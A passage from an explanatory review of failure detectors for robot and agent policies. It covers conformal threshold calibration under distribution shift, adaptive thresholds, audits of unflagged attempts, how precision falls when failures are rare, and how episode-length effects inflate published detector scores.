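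Rajaprakash and colleagues also varied the limit and measured the area under the curve of detection rate against false-alarm rate. This area rose in all four settings, for example from 0.26 to 0.38 for π₀ on the real arm. It covers only the false-alarm rates that the thresholds reached, so it is not comparable to an ordinary AUROC, and it can grow just because the thresholds span a wider range.

Another version trained the detector entirely in simulation and used altered real attempts only for calibration. On the real arm, this detector had an average F1 of 0.52, compared with 0.48 for one trained and calibrated on the smaller set of real attempts.

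### Knowing the changes in advance

The method relies on the designer to guess what will change. The simulated results are encouraging on this point, because LIBERO-Plus also moves the camera and the robot's starting position, changes the altered recordings did not include. But adding more kinds of change did not reliably help. When Rajaprakash and colleagues tried other lighting, other tabletops and instructions in the passive voice, pooling these generally gave a lower F1 than the original extra objects and rewordings. They acknowledge that detection may still degrade under changes outside the set, and that the method does not restore the formal guarantee.

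Even a complete list of possible changes does not show how often each will occur. For π₀ in simulation, the calibration set had 45 successful runs in normal scenes and 53 in altered ones. A limit of 10 percent over this mixture permits a false-alarm rate of about 18 percent in altered scenes if normal scenes cause no false alarms. A robot that then works only in altered scenes would exceed the limit, even though the calibration set included such scenes. An operator who knows the possible conditions but not how common they are can calculate a threshold for each and use the highest. This keeps false alarms within the limit in every listed condition, but more failures are missed.

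### Recent and reweighted calibration data

An operator who can't forecast the changes can recalibrate the threshold on the latest successes. The survey *Conformal Methods for Quantifying Uncertainty in Spatiotemporal Data* (2022) describes this approach for time series, where a fixed window of recent data moves forward. In the earlier example, suppose the scores of successful attempts rise by 5 points and the window holds the last 50 successes. The false-alarm rate jumps from 10 to 22 percent. It falls to about 14 percent when half of the successes in the window come from after the change, and to about 10 percent when all of them do. The rate recovers faster with a shorter window, but a threshold based on fewer successes varies more by chance.

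Weighting keeps the old recordings and changes how much each counts. Suppose 40 of 50 calibration successes took place in daylight and 10 in dim light, but the robot now works half of the time in dim light. Each dim attempt gets a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and each daylight attempt 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The threshold is then roughly the score below which 90 percent of the total weight lies. (The exact version also gives the new attempt a weight, as the "+ 1" does in the unweighted formula.)

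Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, attribute this method to Tibshirani and colleagues and give its two requirements. The ratio between new and old frequencies must be known or very accurately estimated, and the relation between conditions and outcomes must stay the same. Weighting can therefore correct for more evening work, but not for lighting that is missing from the recordings or for a new policy version that changes the scores in every kind of light.

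### Moving the threshold after each error

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced for predictions over time, needs no model of the change. It replaces the fixed limit α with a working limit α_t and updates it after each observed outcome:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ × (α − err_t).

For a robot alarm, t counts successful attempts and γ is the step size. The error err_t is 1 if the alarm interrupted successful attempt t, or would have, and 0 otherwise. The threshold for the next attempt is the conformal threshold for the new working limit. A false alarm lowers the working limit, which raises the threshold.

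With α = 0.10, γ = 0.02 and the 50 calibration peaks from the earlier example, a few steps look like this.

| Success | False alarm? | Working limit afterwards | Next threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0.100 | 46th-lowest peak |
| 1 | Yes | 0.082 | 47th |
| 2 | No | 0.084 | 47th |
| 3 | Yes | 0.066 | 48th |
| 4 | Yes | 0.048 | 49th |
| 5 | No | 0.050 | 49th |

Nine successes without an alarm undo the effect of one false alarm, so the working limit settles only when about one success in ten raises an alarm. Two more false alarms in a row would lower it to 0.014. Fifty peaks are too few for a limit that strict, so the alarm would stay silent and miss any failure until three successes had raised the limit again.

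Gibbs and Candès prove that after T outcomes the observed error rate differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT),

where α₁ is the first working limit. This holds however the data change; as *When World Models Lie* (2026) also notes, it does not require exchangeability. In the example, the bound is 46/T, so it takes 920 successes to guarantee a rate within 5 percentage points of the target. With the step size of 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès used on stock-market data, it takes 3,620. Larger steps shorten the wait but make the threshold jump about. The best step size depends on how fast conditions change, which nobody knows beforehand, and *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives a version that adapts to it.

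The bound also applies only to the average over the whole period, so an alarm could meet it while interrupting 30 percent of successful runs every evening and almost none during the day.

Jadhav and colleagues apply the same idea directly to the threshold of a robot alarm, with scores between 0 and 1. With a step size of 0.05 and a target false-alarm rate of 10 percent, each false alarm raises the threshold by 0.045 and each success without an alarm lowers it by 0.005. A failed attempt leaves it unchanged, because an alarm on a failure is correct. When the researchers also updated the threshold after failures, correct alarms counted as errors and raised the threshold. The false-alarm rate fell to 0.5 percent, but the alarm caught only 29 percent of failures instead of 94 percent.

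They tested the threshold in simulation, changing the lighting, object colours, camera position or gripper wear every 60 attempts. Its overall false-alarm rate was 8 to 9 percent on each of six suites, one of which they had used to design the method, compared with 8 to 23 percent for *SAFE*'s fixed band. The threshold's false-alarm rate rose to between 19 and 37 percent when the lighting and the objects changed together. In one of these suites, 78 percent of attempts failed under the double change, which left only about 13 successes in 60 attempts for correcting the threshold.

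To correct the order of the scores, Jadhav and colleagues also refit the detector's last layer after every attempt, using that attempt's outcome. On the real-arm recordings, this raised the average AUROC from 0.54 to 0.66 after a switch. It made no difference during the first ten attempts, and before any switch the refitted detector did worse than the unchanged one (0.56 against 0.62). They give no false-alarm rate for the real arms because they had only five calibration attempts per test, too few for a limit of 10 percent.

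### Late and one-sided feedback

All these repairs require data on how attempts ended. When an alarm stops the robot, no one can observe whether the attempt would have failed, and a missed failure may be discovered weeks later or never.

Discarding the stopped attempts lowers the threshold with each recalibration, so the alarm interrupts more and more attempts that would have succeeded. With a false-alarm limit of 10 percent, the tenth of successes with the highest scores never enters the next calibration set. The 90th percentile of what remains is the 81st percentile of all successes, so the next threshold interrupts 19 percent of them. The one after that interrupts 27 percent. Adaptive updates have the same flaw, because successes without an alarm keep lowering the threshold while no confirmed false alarm ever raises it.

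A threshold set to limit missed failures has the opposite error. It comes out too high if people notice mainly the failures that the alarm caught, because the calibration set then lacks the failures that are harder to spot.

*Stochastic Online Conformal Prediction with Semi-Bandit Feedback* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2024) addresses a related statistical problem, calibrating a system that learns the right answer only if its own set of suggestions contains it. But *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) points out that earlier methods for such partial feedback assume independent data from an unchanging source, which rules out changes in tasks, scenes or robots.

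Jadhav and colleagues used their recordings to test the effects of late, missing and wrong outcomes. In simulation, receiving outcomes five attempts late or losing half of them made no clear difference to how well the detector ranked attempts. On the real arms, which supplied far fewer outcomes, losing half lowered the AUROC by 0.06, about half the gain from refitting. Wrong outcomes did more consistent harm. When a fifth of outcomes were wrong, the AUROC fell in all five simulated test suites. Only the refitting step received the imperfect outcomes, so these tests do not show how they would affect the moving threshold.

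### Random audits of unflagged attempts

An operator can estimate how many failures the alarm missed by checking the outcomes of a random sample of unflagged attempts. If each unflagged attempt has a 10 percent chance of being checked, each missed failure found represents about ten missed failures. The sample must be random because failures that attract attention are not typical of the rest.

Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, add this weighting to the adaptive update. Their method divides each step by p, the probability of observing the outcome, and leaves the threshold unchanged when the outcome is unknown. With p = 0.1, the threshold moves a tenth as often but ten times as far. In tests on stock prices with a tenth of the outcomes visible, small step sizes kept coverage near its 90 percent target, while large ones produced far wider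 prediction intervals. The guarantee again applies to the long run, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that robots usually work for a limited time.

The main drawback of audits is that many are needed when failures are rare. In the cost example, setting B catches 12 of the 20 failures in 1,000 attempts and leaves about 978 attempts unflagged, including the other 8 failures. Auditing a tenth of the unflagged attempts takes about 98 checks. At 2 minutes each, these take more than three hours and find an average of 0.8 missed failures.

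There is a 43 percent chance that the audits find no missed failures. In that case, the operator could be 90 percent confident only that at most 2.3 percent of unflagged attempts, or about 23, fail. Since the alarm caught 12 failures, the operator could not rule out a miss rate of 65 percent. Finding ten missed failures would take about 1,200 audits, or 40 hours.

Audits are more productive if the operator concentrates on attempts that scored close to the threshold and weights each result by the inverse of that attempt's probability of being audited. Low-scoring attempts still need some audits, because a robot that confidently follows the wrong instruction can fail without an unusual score. Skalse, Pona and colleagues prove in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) that adapting the audit rate in this way cannot improve the worst-case guarantee, though it may help when the data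 have a pattern to exploit.

Skalse and colleagues study a stricter case, in which the system either makes a prediction or asks for the true answer, and never learns whether its predictions were right. Over T rounds, their method asks at random in a share T^(−1/3) of them, which is 10 percent of 1,000 rounds and 1 percent of a million. A new installation therefore needs the largest share of its work audited. The guaranteed limit on the shortfall in coverage shrinks at the same rate as the share of rounds in which the method asks.

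To identify false alarms, the operator has to let some flagged attempts continue, because audits of silent attempts do not reveal them. Jadhav and colleagues simulated this by stopping only half of the flagged attempts. In setting B, this would let 6 of the 12 detected failures continue to the end, losing 40 minutes each, or 240 minutes per 1,000 attempts. Where a failure could injure someone or break equipment, a person would have to watch these attempts and be ready to stop the robot.

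### When a percentile is only a rule of thumb

Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, set a warning threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from unaltered simulated attempts. They call it a calibration rule rather than a safety guarantee, because conformal guarantees do not automatically hold when time steps are dependent or conditions change. Their detector shows both problems. The percentile applies to single steps, so even on the attempts used to set the threshold, the best version started an average of 3.32 warnings per attempt. They trained this version on attempts with part of the camera image blacked out. Within failed attempts of that kind, it separated the steps just before a failure from earlier ones with an AUROC of 0.97, but the AUROC fell to 0.69 when the image was displaced instead.

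A percentile threshold is a guarantee only if it is calculated from whole attempts not used in training, if there are enough of them for the chosen limit, and if the robot still operates under the conditions in which they were recorded. Otherwise it is a rule of thumb, and the operator has to measure the error rates it produces. A threshold's documentation should therefore list the policy version, tasks, camera positions and dates of the calibration attempts.

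After the task, scene or robot changes, a quick way to check the threshold is to collect a batch of new successful runs with the alarm recording but not stopping the robot. If the false-alarm rate is still 10 percent, 50 successful runs would produce ten or more false alarms only about 2 percent of the time, so a count that high is a good reason to recalibrate.

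## Why most alarms are false when failures are rare

A detector can stay within its false-alarm limit even when most of its alarms are false. In the laboratory example, where half of the attempts failed, 90 percent of the alarms were right. If the same detector monitors a robot that fails in 20 of 1,000 attempts, it raises 18 true alarms and 98 false ones, so only 15.5 percent of its alarms are right.

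The detector still catches 90 percent of failures and flags 10 percent of successes. Precision falls because the workplace has 49 successes for every failure, and each success can trigger a false alarm.

### Calculating precision from the failure rate

Bayes' rule gives the precision for any failure rate:

precision = (failure rate × TPR) / (failure rate × TPR + (1 − failure rate) × FPR)

The numerator is the share of all attempts that fail and raise an alarm. The denominator adds the share that succeed and raise one. At a failure rate of 2 percent, the first share is 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.018 and the second is 0.98 × 0.10 = 0.098, so the fraction of alarms that correspond to real failures is 0.018/0.116, or 15.5 percent.

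The same rule is easier to use in terms of odds:

true alarms per false alarm = failures per success × (TPR / FPR)

The detector affects only the last ratio, which is 9 in the example. In the laboratory, with one failure per success, there are nine true alarms for each false one. At the workplace, with one failure per 49 successes, the ratio of true to false alarms is 9/49, or one true alarm for about every 5.4 false ones.

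The table applies the rule to 1,000 attempts at four failure rates. The last column gives the false-alarm rate at which half the alarms would be true, assuming the detector still caught 90 percent of failures.

| Failure rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision | False-alarm rate for 50% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 90% | 90% |
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% | 10% |
| 2% | 18 | 98 | 15.5% | 1.8% |
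| 0.5% | 4.5 | 99.5 | 4.3% | 0.45% |

Catching more failures would hardly improve precision. A detector that caught all 20 failures at the workplace but still flagged 10 percent of successes would have a precision of 16.9 percent. Only a large cut in false alarms would raise precision much, and that is hard to certify. The conformal formula requires at least 54 calibration successes for a false-alarm limit of 1.8 percent and 221 for a limit of 0.45 percent. Several of the real-robot tests described earlier had between 8 and 20.

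Raising the threshold also makes the detector miss more failures. If the peak scores of successes and failures are normally distributed with equal spread, a detector with the example's error rates has an AUROC of about 0.965, which most papers would report as excellent. At a failure rate of 2 percent, this detector catches only 63 percent of failures when the threshold is set so that half of its alarms are true. At a failure rate of 0.5 percent, it catches 37 percent with the threshold set by the same rule.

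An alarm with low precision can still save time. If a needless stop takes 2 minutes and a missed failure takes 40, as before, the alarm saves time when its precision is above 4.8 percent. The example detector is well above that level at a failure rate of 2 percent but slightly below it at 0.5 percent, where 1,000 attempts lose 219 minutes with the alarm and 200 without it.

### Test sets with many failures

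Researchers need many failures to measure a detection rate, so they choose hard tasks, alter the scene or collect equal numbers of successes and failures, as *SAFE* did on its real robot. In one of its simulated tests, *SAFE* also left out a task, picking up a drink can, because the policy succeeded 98 percent of the time, but that is the sort of task a business might give a robot.

*SAFE* reports AUROC and balanced accuracy, which are calculated from the detection and false-alarm rates. Neither rate depends on the share of attempts that fail, so leaving that share out does not affect these measures. Precision, ordinary accuracy and F1 do depend on it, and a useless alarm can score well on them if the test set has a high share of failures.

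F1, which combines precision and detection rate, shows this clearly. An alarm that always sounds catches every failure, and its precision equals the failure rate, so its F1 is

2 × failure rate / (1 + failure rate).

In the real-robot test by Rajaprakash and colleagues with the policy π₀, this constant alarm had an F1 of 0.73. The original *SAFE* detector averaged 0.41 over false-alarm limits from 10 to 90 percent, and the best version trained or calibrated on altered scenes averaged 0.58. At a failure rate of 2 percent, the constant alarm's F1 would fall to 0.04. The laboratory detector's F1 would also fall, from 0.90 to 0.26, but would still be much higher than the constant alarm's.

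Shangguan, Chitale and colleagues (2026) report an even plainer case in *PREFAIL*. Their robot arm carries an object on a flat tray at its maximum joint speed, and an attempt fails if the object falls off. They compared their detector with FAIL-Detect, the method of Xu and colleagues, using five scores and two kinds of policy. All ten combinations caught every failure, and precision equalled accuracy in each, at 37 to 39 percent in simulation and 48 to 51 percent on the real robot. Shangguan and colleagues point out that this happens when a detector flags every attempt. Precision and accuracy then both equal the share of attempts that failed. An operator might tolerate a precision of 50 percent, but the same alarm would have a precision of 2 percent on a robot that fails 2 percent of the time.

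The next table gives the share of failures in several test sets. The figures for Rajaprakash and colleagues are calculated from the F1 score of an alarm that always fires.

| Test | Share of attempts that failed |
|---|---|
| *SAFE*, real robot | 50% |
| Podolinsky and colleagues, simulation with the camera partly blocked in half of the attempts | 22% and 34% (two policies) |
| Podolinsky and colleagues, LIBERO-X simulation | 58% |
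| Podolinsky and colleagues, real robot | 64% |
| Rajaprakash and colleagues, simulation | 36% and 71% (two policies) |
| Rajaprakash and colleagues, real robot | 58% and 62% (two policies) |
| Shangguan and colleagues, simulation | about 39% |
| Shangguan and colleagues, real robot | about 50% |

### Published detectors at a failure rate of 2 percent

If a paper gives the rates of both missed failures and false alarms, readers can recalculate precision for rarer failures. The table shows the recalculated precision for the six detector versions that Römer and colleagues tested.

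| Scores that must cross | Threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Precision if 50% fail | Precision if 2% fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Constant | 0.59 | 0.13 | 82% | 8.5% |
| Both | Band | 0.72 | 0.16 | 82% | 8.4% |
| Both | Separate for each step | 0.91 | 0.35 | 72% | 5.0% |
| Either | Constant | 0.93 | 0.57 | 62% | 3.2% |
| Either | Band | 0.98 | 0.82 | 54% | 2.4% |
| Either | Separate for each step | 1.00 | 0.95 | 51% | 2.1% |

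Even the most precise version would raise about 11 false alarms for each true one. That ratio may be too high for a robot in familiar surroundings, because the altered scenes in the tests probably raised the false-alarm rate. If the band's false-alarm rate matched its average limit of 5.5 percent and its detection rate stayed at 0.72, its precision would be 21 percent, so about four out of five alarms would still be false.

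The detector of Shangguan and colleagues did far better than most. On the real robot, it had a precision of 94 percent, a detection rate of 98.5 percent and an accuracy of 96 percent. These figures imply a false-alarm rate of about 6 percent, so at a failure rate of 2 percent its precision would be about 25 percent. That precision could be higher, because they also count an alarm as false if it comes too late for an emergency stop to save the object, and some of their false alarms may have been late ones.

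In simulation, the most accurate version had a precision of 99.5 percent, which probably reflects a single false alarm in roughly 350 successful test attempts. If only 2 percent of attempts failed, its precision would be about 88 percent. But one false alarm is too little data to rule out a false-alarm rate of 1.3 percent with 95 percent confidence, and at that rate the precision would be about 60 percent. When failures are rare, a difference of one percentage point in the false-alarm rate can change precision this much, and a few hundred successful attempts are too few to measure that difference.

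The AUROC of *SAFE* on new tasks in simulation is 0.78, which allows a rough estimate of its precision. If scores are again normally distributed with equal spread, a threshold that flags 10 percent of successes catches about 42 percent of failures. At a failure rate of 2 percent, only 8 percent of the alarms would then be true. On the same assumptions, any threshold that catches at least 1 percent of failures would produce more false alarms than true ones. The exact figures depend on the extreme scores, which may not follow a normal distribution, but an AUROC near 0.8 is clearly too low for a reliable alarm on a robot that rarely fails.

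All these workplace precisions are calculated from tests in simulation or laboratories. Ordinary work may change the error rates as well as the failure rate.

### A guaranteed precision and the failure rate behind it

Podolinsky and colleagues go further than most by guaranteeing a minimum precision. Learn then Test gives their detector, VLA-TuG, an upper limit α on the false-alarm rate and a lower limit β on the early detection rate. Precision rises with detection and falls with false alarms, so the worst case is when both rates sit exactly at their limits:

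precision ≥ (failure rate × β) / (failure rate × β + (1 − failure rate) × α)

Early detections are a subset of all detections, so the bound also holds when late alarms count as true. Podolinsky and colleagues report bounds of 58 to 71 percent on the LIBERO-X tasks.

In the row where both limits are 15 percent, α and β cancel out, so the bound equals the failure rate behind these numbers, 58.1 percent. That roughly matches the recordings, in which 1,258 of 2,180 attempts failed. The last column recalculates the bound for a robot that fails in 2 percent of attempts.

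| False-alarm limit | Required early detection rate | Reported bound on precision | Bound at a 2% failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 15% | 58.1% | 2.0% |
| 20% | 35% | 70.7% | 3.4% |
| 25% | 35% | 65.7% | 2.8% |
| 30% | 45% | 67.4% | 3.0% |
| 40% | 55% | 65.8% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 65% | 64.3% | 2.6% |

An alarm that sounds at random has a precision equal to the failure rate. On LIBERO-X, random alarms would be right 58 percent of the time. The best guarantee is only 13 percentage points higher, and the guarantee in the first row is no better than chance.

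VLA-TuG performed better than its guarantee. With a false-alarm limit of 20 percent, it had a false-alarm rate of 10.4 percent, detected 58 percent of failures early, and had a precision of 90 percent on familiar tasks. At a failure rate of 2 percent, the same detection and false-alarm rates would give a precision of about 10 percent, or slightly more if late detections count.

β would have to be 49 times α to guarantee that half of the alarms are true at that failure rate. If the alarm had to catch half of the failures in time, the false-alarm limit would be about 1 percent. Guaranteeing that limit with the p-value cut-off used for VLA-TuG would take at least 597 successful calibration runs with no false alarms, but its largest calibration set had 90.

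### The same fall in software and finance

Monitors for software agents have the same problem. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) studied language-model agents that handle customer requests and sometimes stop before finishing, without reporting an error. In their test set, 87 percent of runs failed, and a detector caught 63 percent of the failures at a 10 percent false-alarm rate, so 98 percent of its alarms were correct. They calculated that this share would fall to 25 percent if 5 percent of runs failed and to 6 percent if 1 percent did. Halving the false-alarm rate would raise these figures only to 38 and 10 percent. They conclude that such a monitor should be used to prioritize runs for human review, not to replace the review.

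In a study of financial data, measured precision, the share of detections that were real, fell when real events were rarer. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, examined a program that searches stock-index futures prices for the sudden moves that follow official economic announcements, and used published calendars to check which detections were real. All the central-bank meeting dates had an announcement, and every detection among them was real. Among first Fridays of the month, 82 percent of which had an announcement, 91 percent of detections were real. On a third set of dates, only 10.5 percent of which had an announcement, precision was 18.3 percent. This was close to the 17.7 percent predicted by Bayes' rule and far below the 95.5 percent average of the first two results.

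### Measuring the failure rate at the workplace

The calculation needs the robot's failure rate at its actual job, and test sets are a poor guide to that rate. For example, Rajaprakash and colleagues trained their detector partly on recordings of the policy π₀ in ordinary simulated scenes, where it failed in 16 of 452 attempts, or 3.5 percent. In the altered scenes they used for testing, the same policy failed ten times as often.

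An operator should measure the failure rate in the same unit as the false-alarm rate, such as per pick. A robot that usually drops one object in a shift of 200 picks has a failure rate of 0.5 percent per pick, even though it drops something in most shifts.

People also intervene when nothing is wrong, so the intervention rate is not a substitute for the failure rate. In the workplace example, staff answer 116 alarms and clear up 2 missed failures, so they intervene in 118 of 1,000 attempts. An operator who took 11.8 percent as the failure rate would calculate a precision of 55 percent, but the actual precision is 15.5 percent. A robot's advertised intervention rate is useful for planning staff, but it measures how often the robot fails only if every intervention was necessary and nobody overlooked a failure.

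The best time to count failures is before the alarm can stop the robot. Even so, a short trial gives only a rough estimate of the failure rate. Ten failures in 500 attempts suggest a rate of 2 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 3.7 percent. Over that range, the example detector's precision could be anywhere from 8 to 25 percent. If 300 attempts produce no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 percent, and the precision is then probably no higher than about 8 percent.

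Podolinsky and colleagues suggest updating the failure rate with a moving average while the robot works. This would keep the estimated precision current, but with an active alarm, the update needs the audits and continued attempts described in the previous section.

### When the mix of cases changes too

The recalculations above change the failure rate but hold the detector's two error rates constant. In practice, the error rates can also change, because they are averages over easy and hard cases, and a workplace has a different mix of these from a laboratory.

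Suppose the laboratory detector flags 3 percent of successes in ordinary scenes and 17 percent in altered ones. A test with equal numbers of successes in each kind of scene gives a false-alarm rate of 10 percent. If 95 percent of the workplace's successes take place in ordinary scenes, the false-alarm rate there is 3.7 percent. At a 2 percent failure rate, precision is then 33 percent, about twice the earlier estimate.

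The kinds of failure may also differ between the laboratory and the workplace. Suppose the detector catches 95 percent of conspicuous failures, such as dropped objects, but only half of the quiet ones, such as picking up the wrong object. If most failures in the laboratory test are conspicuous, the overall detection rate can be 90 percent there but 72.5 percent at a workplace where the two kinds are equally common. Precision would drop only from 33 to 29 percent, but the detector would miss more than a quarter of the failures instead of a tenth.

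Some evidence suggests that detectors do differ this much between kinds of failure. Naagarajan and Streif's activation-based detector had an AUROC of 0.90 for runs in which the agent took a wrong action and 0.76 for runs in which it gave up, although the data included only 21 successful runs. In the financial study, the program found 90 percent of the central bank's announcements but only about 66 percent of those in the third set. If the 90 percent rate had been wrongly applied to the third set, Bayes' rule would have predicted a precision of 23 percent instead of 18. So most of the fall in precision came from the failure rate and the rest from the mix of cases.

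New tasks can raise both the missed-failure rate and the false-alarm rate. If VLA-TuG had the same error rates as it did on new tasks with a false-alarm limit of 20 percent, and the failure rate were 2 percent, fewer than 5 percent of its alarms would be correct, compared with about 10 percent on familiar tasks.

Correcting only the failure rate is not always enough. Podolinsky and colleagues checked how often the precision on new tasks stayed above its bound. With a false-alarm limit of 40 percent, the bound held in 8 of 10 certified runs when they used the calibration set's failure rate, and in all 10 when they used the new tasks' rate. With a limit of 50 percent, the same correction reduced the number of runs in which the bound held from 7 to 6. The bound assumes that the false-alarm rate stays within the limit, but in those runs it averaged 59 percent on the new tasks.

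### Better policies make alarms less precise

A robot's policy usually improves over time, which lowers the precision of an unchanged detector. If an update cuts failures from 10 to 2 percent, the example detector goes from 90 true and 90 false alarms per 1,000 attempts to 18 true and 98 false ones. The people who answer the alarms see fewer of them, but the share that are false rises from 50 to about 84 percent, so they may well conclude that the detector has broken.

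The false-alarm rate helps distinguish the two explanations. If it is still near 10 percent, the detector is working as before and the robot has improved. If it has risen, the update has probably changed the scores, and the operator needs to recalibrate. Each time the failure rate halves, the false-alarm rate must also roughly halve to keep precision constant at the same detection rate. A detector may therefore become inadequate as the robot's policy improves, even if its AUROC hasn't changed.

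The remaining failures may also be harder to detect. Developers tend to fix conspicuous and frequent mistakes first, which could leave a larger share of failures in which the robot confidently does the wrong thing. This would lower the detection rate as failures become rare, by an amount that depends on the robot and the task.

With the times used above, the example detector saves time only if at least one attempt in about 180 fails. If failures are rarer than that, the operator needs a better detector, a higher threshold or a quicker response to alarms.

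Responding to an alarm can take very little time. Shangguan and colleagues slowed a robot arm as the predicted risk rose, instead of stopping it. In one real-robot demonstration, a movement planned to take 1.2 seconds would have dropped the object after 0.86 seconds. With the speed control, the arm finished safely in 1.3 seconds, while moving slowly throughout would have taken at least 1.8 seconds. If a needless slowdown also adds a tenth of a second and a dropped object takes a minute to clear up, the alarm loses no time overall even if only 1 in 600 warnings is right.

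## How test procedures raise detector scores

Recalculating precision for a lower failure rate corrects only one cause of inflated scores. The detection and false-alarm rates used in that calculation also depend on how researchers ran the test, including when attempts ended, how they scored late alarms, which data they used to choose the settings, and how the failures came about.

### A clock as a failure detector

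In most tests, an attempt ends as soon as the robot succeeds, while a failing robot continues until the time limit, so failed attempts last longer. Under the any-step rule, length alone can separate failures from successes. If every success takes at most 30 steps and every failure runs to step 60, an alarm that always sounds at step 31 catches every failure and interrupts no successes, without using a camera or any other sensor.

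In the simulations by Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, where every failure was a timeout, a score that only counted steps had an AUROC of 1.000. Their detector of stalled progress had an AUROC of 0.979 over whole attempts, but only 0.637 when they restricted it to an early part of each task. In one of their two main tests, stopping every unfinished attempt at step 168 raised the cost of each completed task by 0.004 resets compared with never intervening, while acting on the progress detector's alarms raised it by 0.084.

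A detector can legitimately use elapsed time, since a robot that has taken twice as long as usual is probably failing. But a time limit is easy to add, so a detector that uses cameras or the policy's internal features should do better than a time limit alone.

Li and colleagues tested this on FIPER, the two-score detector of Römer and colleagues. They replaced its scores with the number of steps so far and kept the same calibration attempts, smoothing options, threshold types and method of choosing settings. With a constant threshold, the modified detector raises an alarm when an attempt has lasted longer than, say, 95 percent of the successful calibration attempts.

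They also calculated the highest balanced accuracy that any clock could reach on the test attempts. A clock that sounds just after step t catches the failures that are still running and leaves alone the successes that have already ended. If F_S(t) and F_F(t) are the shares of successes and failures that have ended by step t, its balanced accuracy is

(1 + F_S(t) − F_F(t)) / 2.

The best step is the one with the largest gap between the two shares. If D is that gap, the ceiling is

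(1 + D) / 2.

Suppose a test has 10 successes and 10 failures. By step 40, nine successes have ended, and so have two failures in which the robot knocked the object off the table. If the gap between the fraction of successes that have ended and the fraction of failures that have ended is never larger than this, D is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 and the ceiling is 0.85. A clock that sounds the alarm at step 41 reaches this ceiling by catching 8 of the 10 failures and interrupting 1 of the 10 successes.

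The table gives balanced accuracies for the five FIPER tasks.

| Task | FIPER | Calibrated clock | Ceiling for any clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | 0.661 | 0.726 | 0.759 |
| Stacking blocks | 0.732 | 0.500 | 0.992 |
| Pushing a T-shaped block (PushT) | 0.712 | 0.971 | 0.995 |
| Folding a rope into a pretzel | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.900 |
| Pushing a chair | 0.969 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The clock matched or beat FIPER on four of the five tasks, although the rope and chair tests had only 20 attempts each. The largest difference was on PushT, where every failure ran to the 38-step limit and almost no success did. Both alarms caught nearly all failures there, but the clock interrupted 6 percent of successes and FIPER 56 percent. The clock's advantage came from fewer false alarms, so its high score doesn't prove that FIPER was only measuring time.

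On the stacking task, the clock never sounded because its chosen settings put the threshold too late. A clock set at the 95th percentile of the lengths of successful calibration attempts would have caught 99 percent of failures and interrupted 3.5 percent of successes. The ceiling is therefore useful alongside the calibrated clock, but nobody could use its threshold in practice because finding it requires the lengths of the test attempts.

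Li and colleagues calculated the ceiling for 25 published sets of attempts from the tests of FIPER, *SAFE* and Agia's Sentinel, which pairs a consistency check with a video model. The ceiling was at least 0.76 in 21 sets. In the other four it was between 0.50 and 0.62, because many successful attempts also ran to the time limit. One of these four sets came from a real robot arm, and every attempt lasted exactly 50 steps, so a detector using only elapsed time could do no better than chance.

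The earlier example of a real robot pushing a chair is among the 21. A clock caught all 10 failures there and flagged 2 of the 10 successes. Its balanced accuracy was 0.90, compared with 0.85 for the consistency check and 0.95 for the video model. Twenty attempts are too few to rank the three methods.

To isolate the effect of the stopping rule, Li and colleagues generated 816 new simulated attempts with the policy GR00T N1.7 and scored them in two ways. The clock's balanced accuracy was 0.500 when all attempts ran for the same fixed time, and 0.965 (95 percent confidence interval 0.946 to 0.981) when the same attempts ended at success. They had fixed the plan in advance, but they acknowledge that the test's design made this result nearly certain. The data could have contradicted only the assumption that most successes end well before the time limit.

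### Comparing attempts at the same moment

One way to remove a clock's advantage is to choose a step, keep only the attempts still running at that step, and count only the alarms raised by then. All these attempts have run for the same length of time, so a clock has a balanced accuracy of exactly 0.5.

At a quarter of the maximum length, FIPER's balanced accuracy was 0.55 for sorting, 0.60 for stacking, 0.53 for PushT and 0.67 for the rope task. The PushT figure is not clearly better than chance, since its confidence interval runs from 0.48 to 0.59. For the chair task, only four successful attempts were still running, which Li and colleagues considered too few to score.

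*SAFE* uses a different correction, scoring each attempt only up to the length of the shortest attempt at the same task. This keeps every attempt in the test, but on four of the FIPER tasks it would score only the first 16 to 24 percent of the maximum length. Under this rule, the AUROC of a simple score based on the policy's output probabilities fell from 0.88 to 0.63. A clock still had an AUROC of 0.59 when the tasks were pooled, because both the shortest length and the failure rate differed between tasks. Reporting each task separately avoids this problem.

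Neither correction is clearly better for choosing a detector. Li and colleagues used each to choose among the scores for the sorting task, and both led to the same choices. But either correction can change the ranking based on whole attempts. Among five detector scores and the clock on the sorting task, 14 of the 15 pairwise rankings reversed at the quarter mark. Without the clock, the data were too limited to establish a reversal among the detectors.

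Detector scores can still reflect more than elapsed time. With GR00T, a score for how unfamiliar the camera images were had AUROCs of 0.73, 0.76 and 0.68 among attempts still running at a quarter, half and three quarters of the maximum length. But in a separate test of 1,248 attempts, adding an image score to a monitor that already used the robot's position and actions raised the AUROC by only 0.0035, less than the 0.02 that Li and colleagues had set as the smallest useful gain. The actions may already contain much of the visual information, since the policy chooses them based on the camera images.

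### Giving more credit to early alarms

A clock usually has to wait until most successes have finished, so a measure that penalises late alarms should lower its score. Römer and colleagues proposed one, which Li and colleagues call time-weighted accuracy. A detected failure earns 1 minus the alarm time as a share of the maximum attempt length, and a missed failure earns 0. The measure is then

(average credit per failure + share of successes left alone) / 2.

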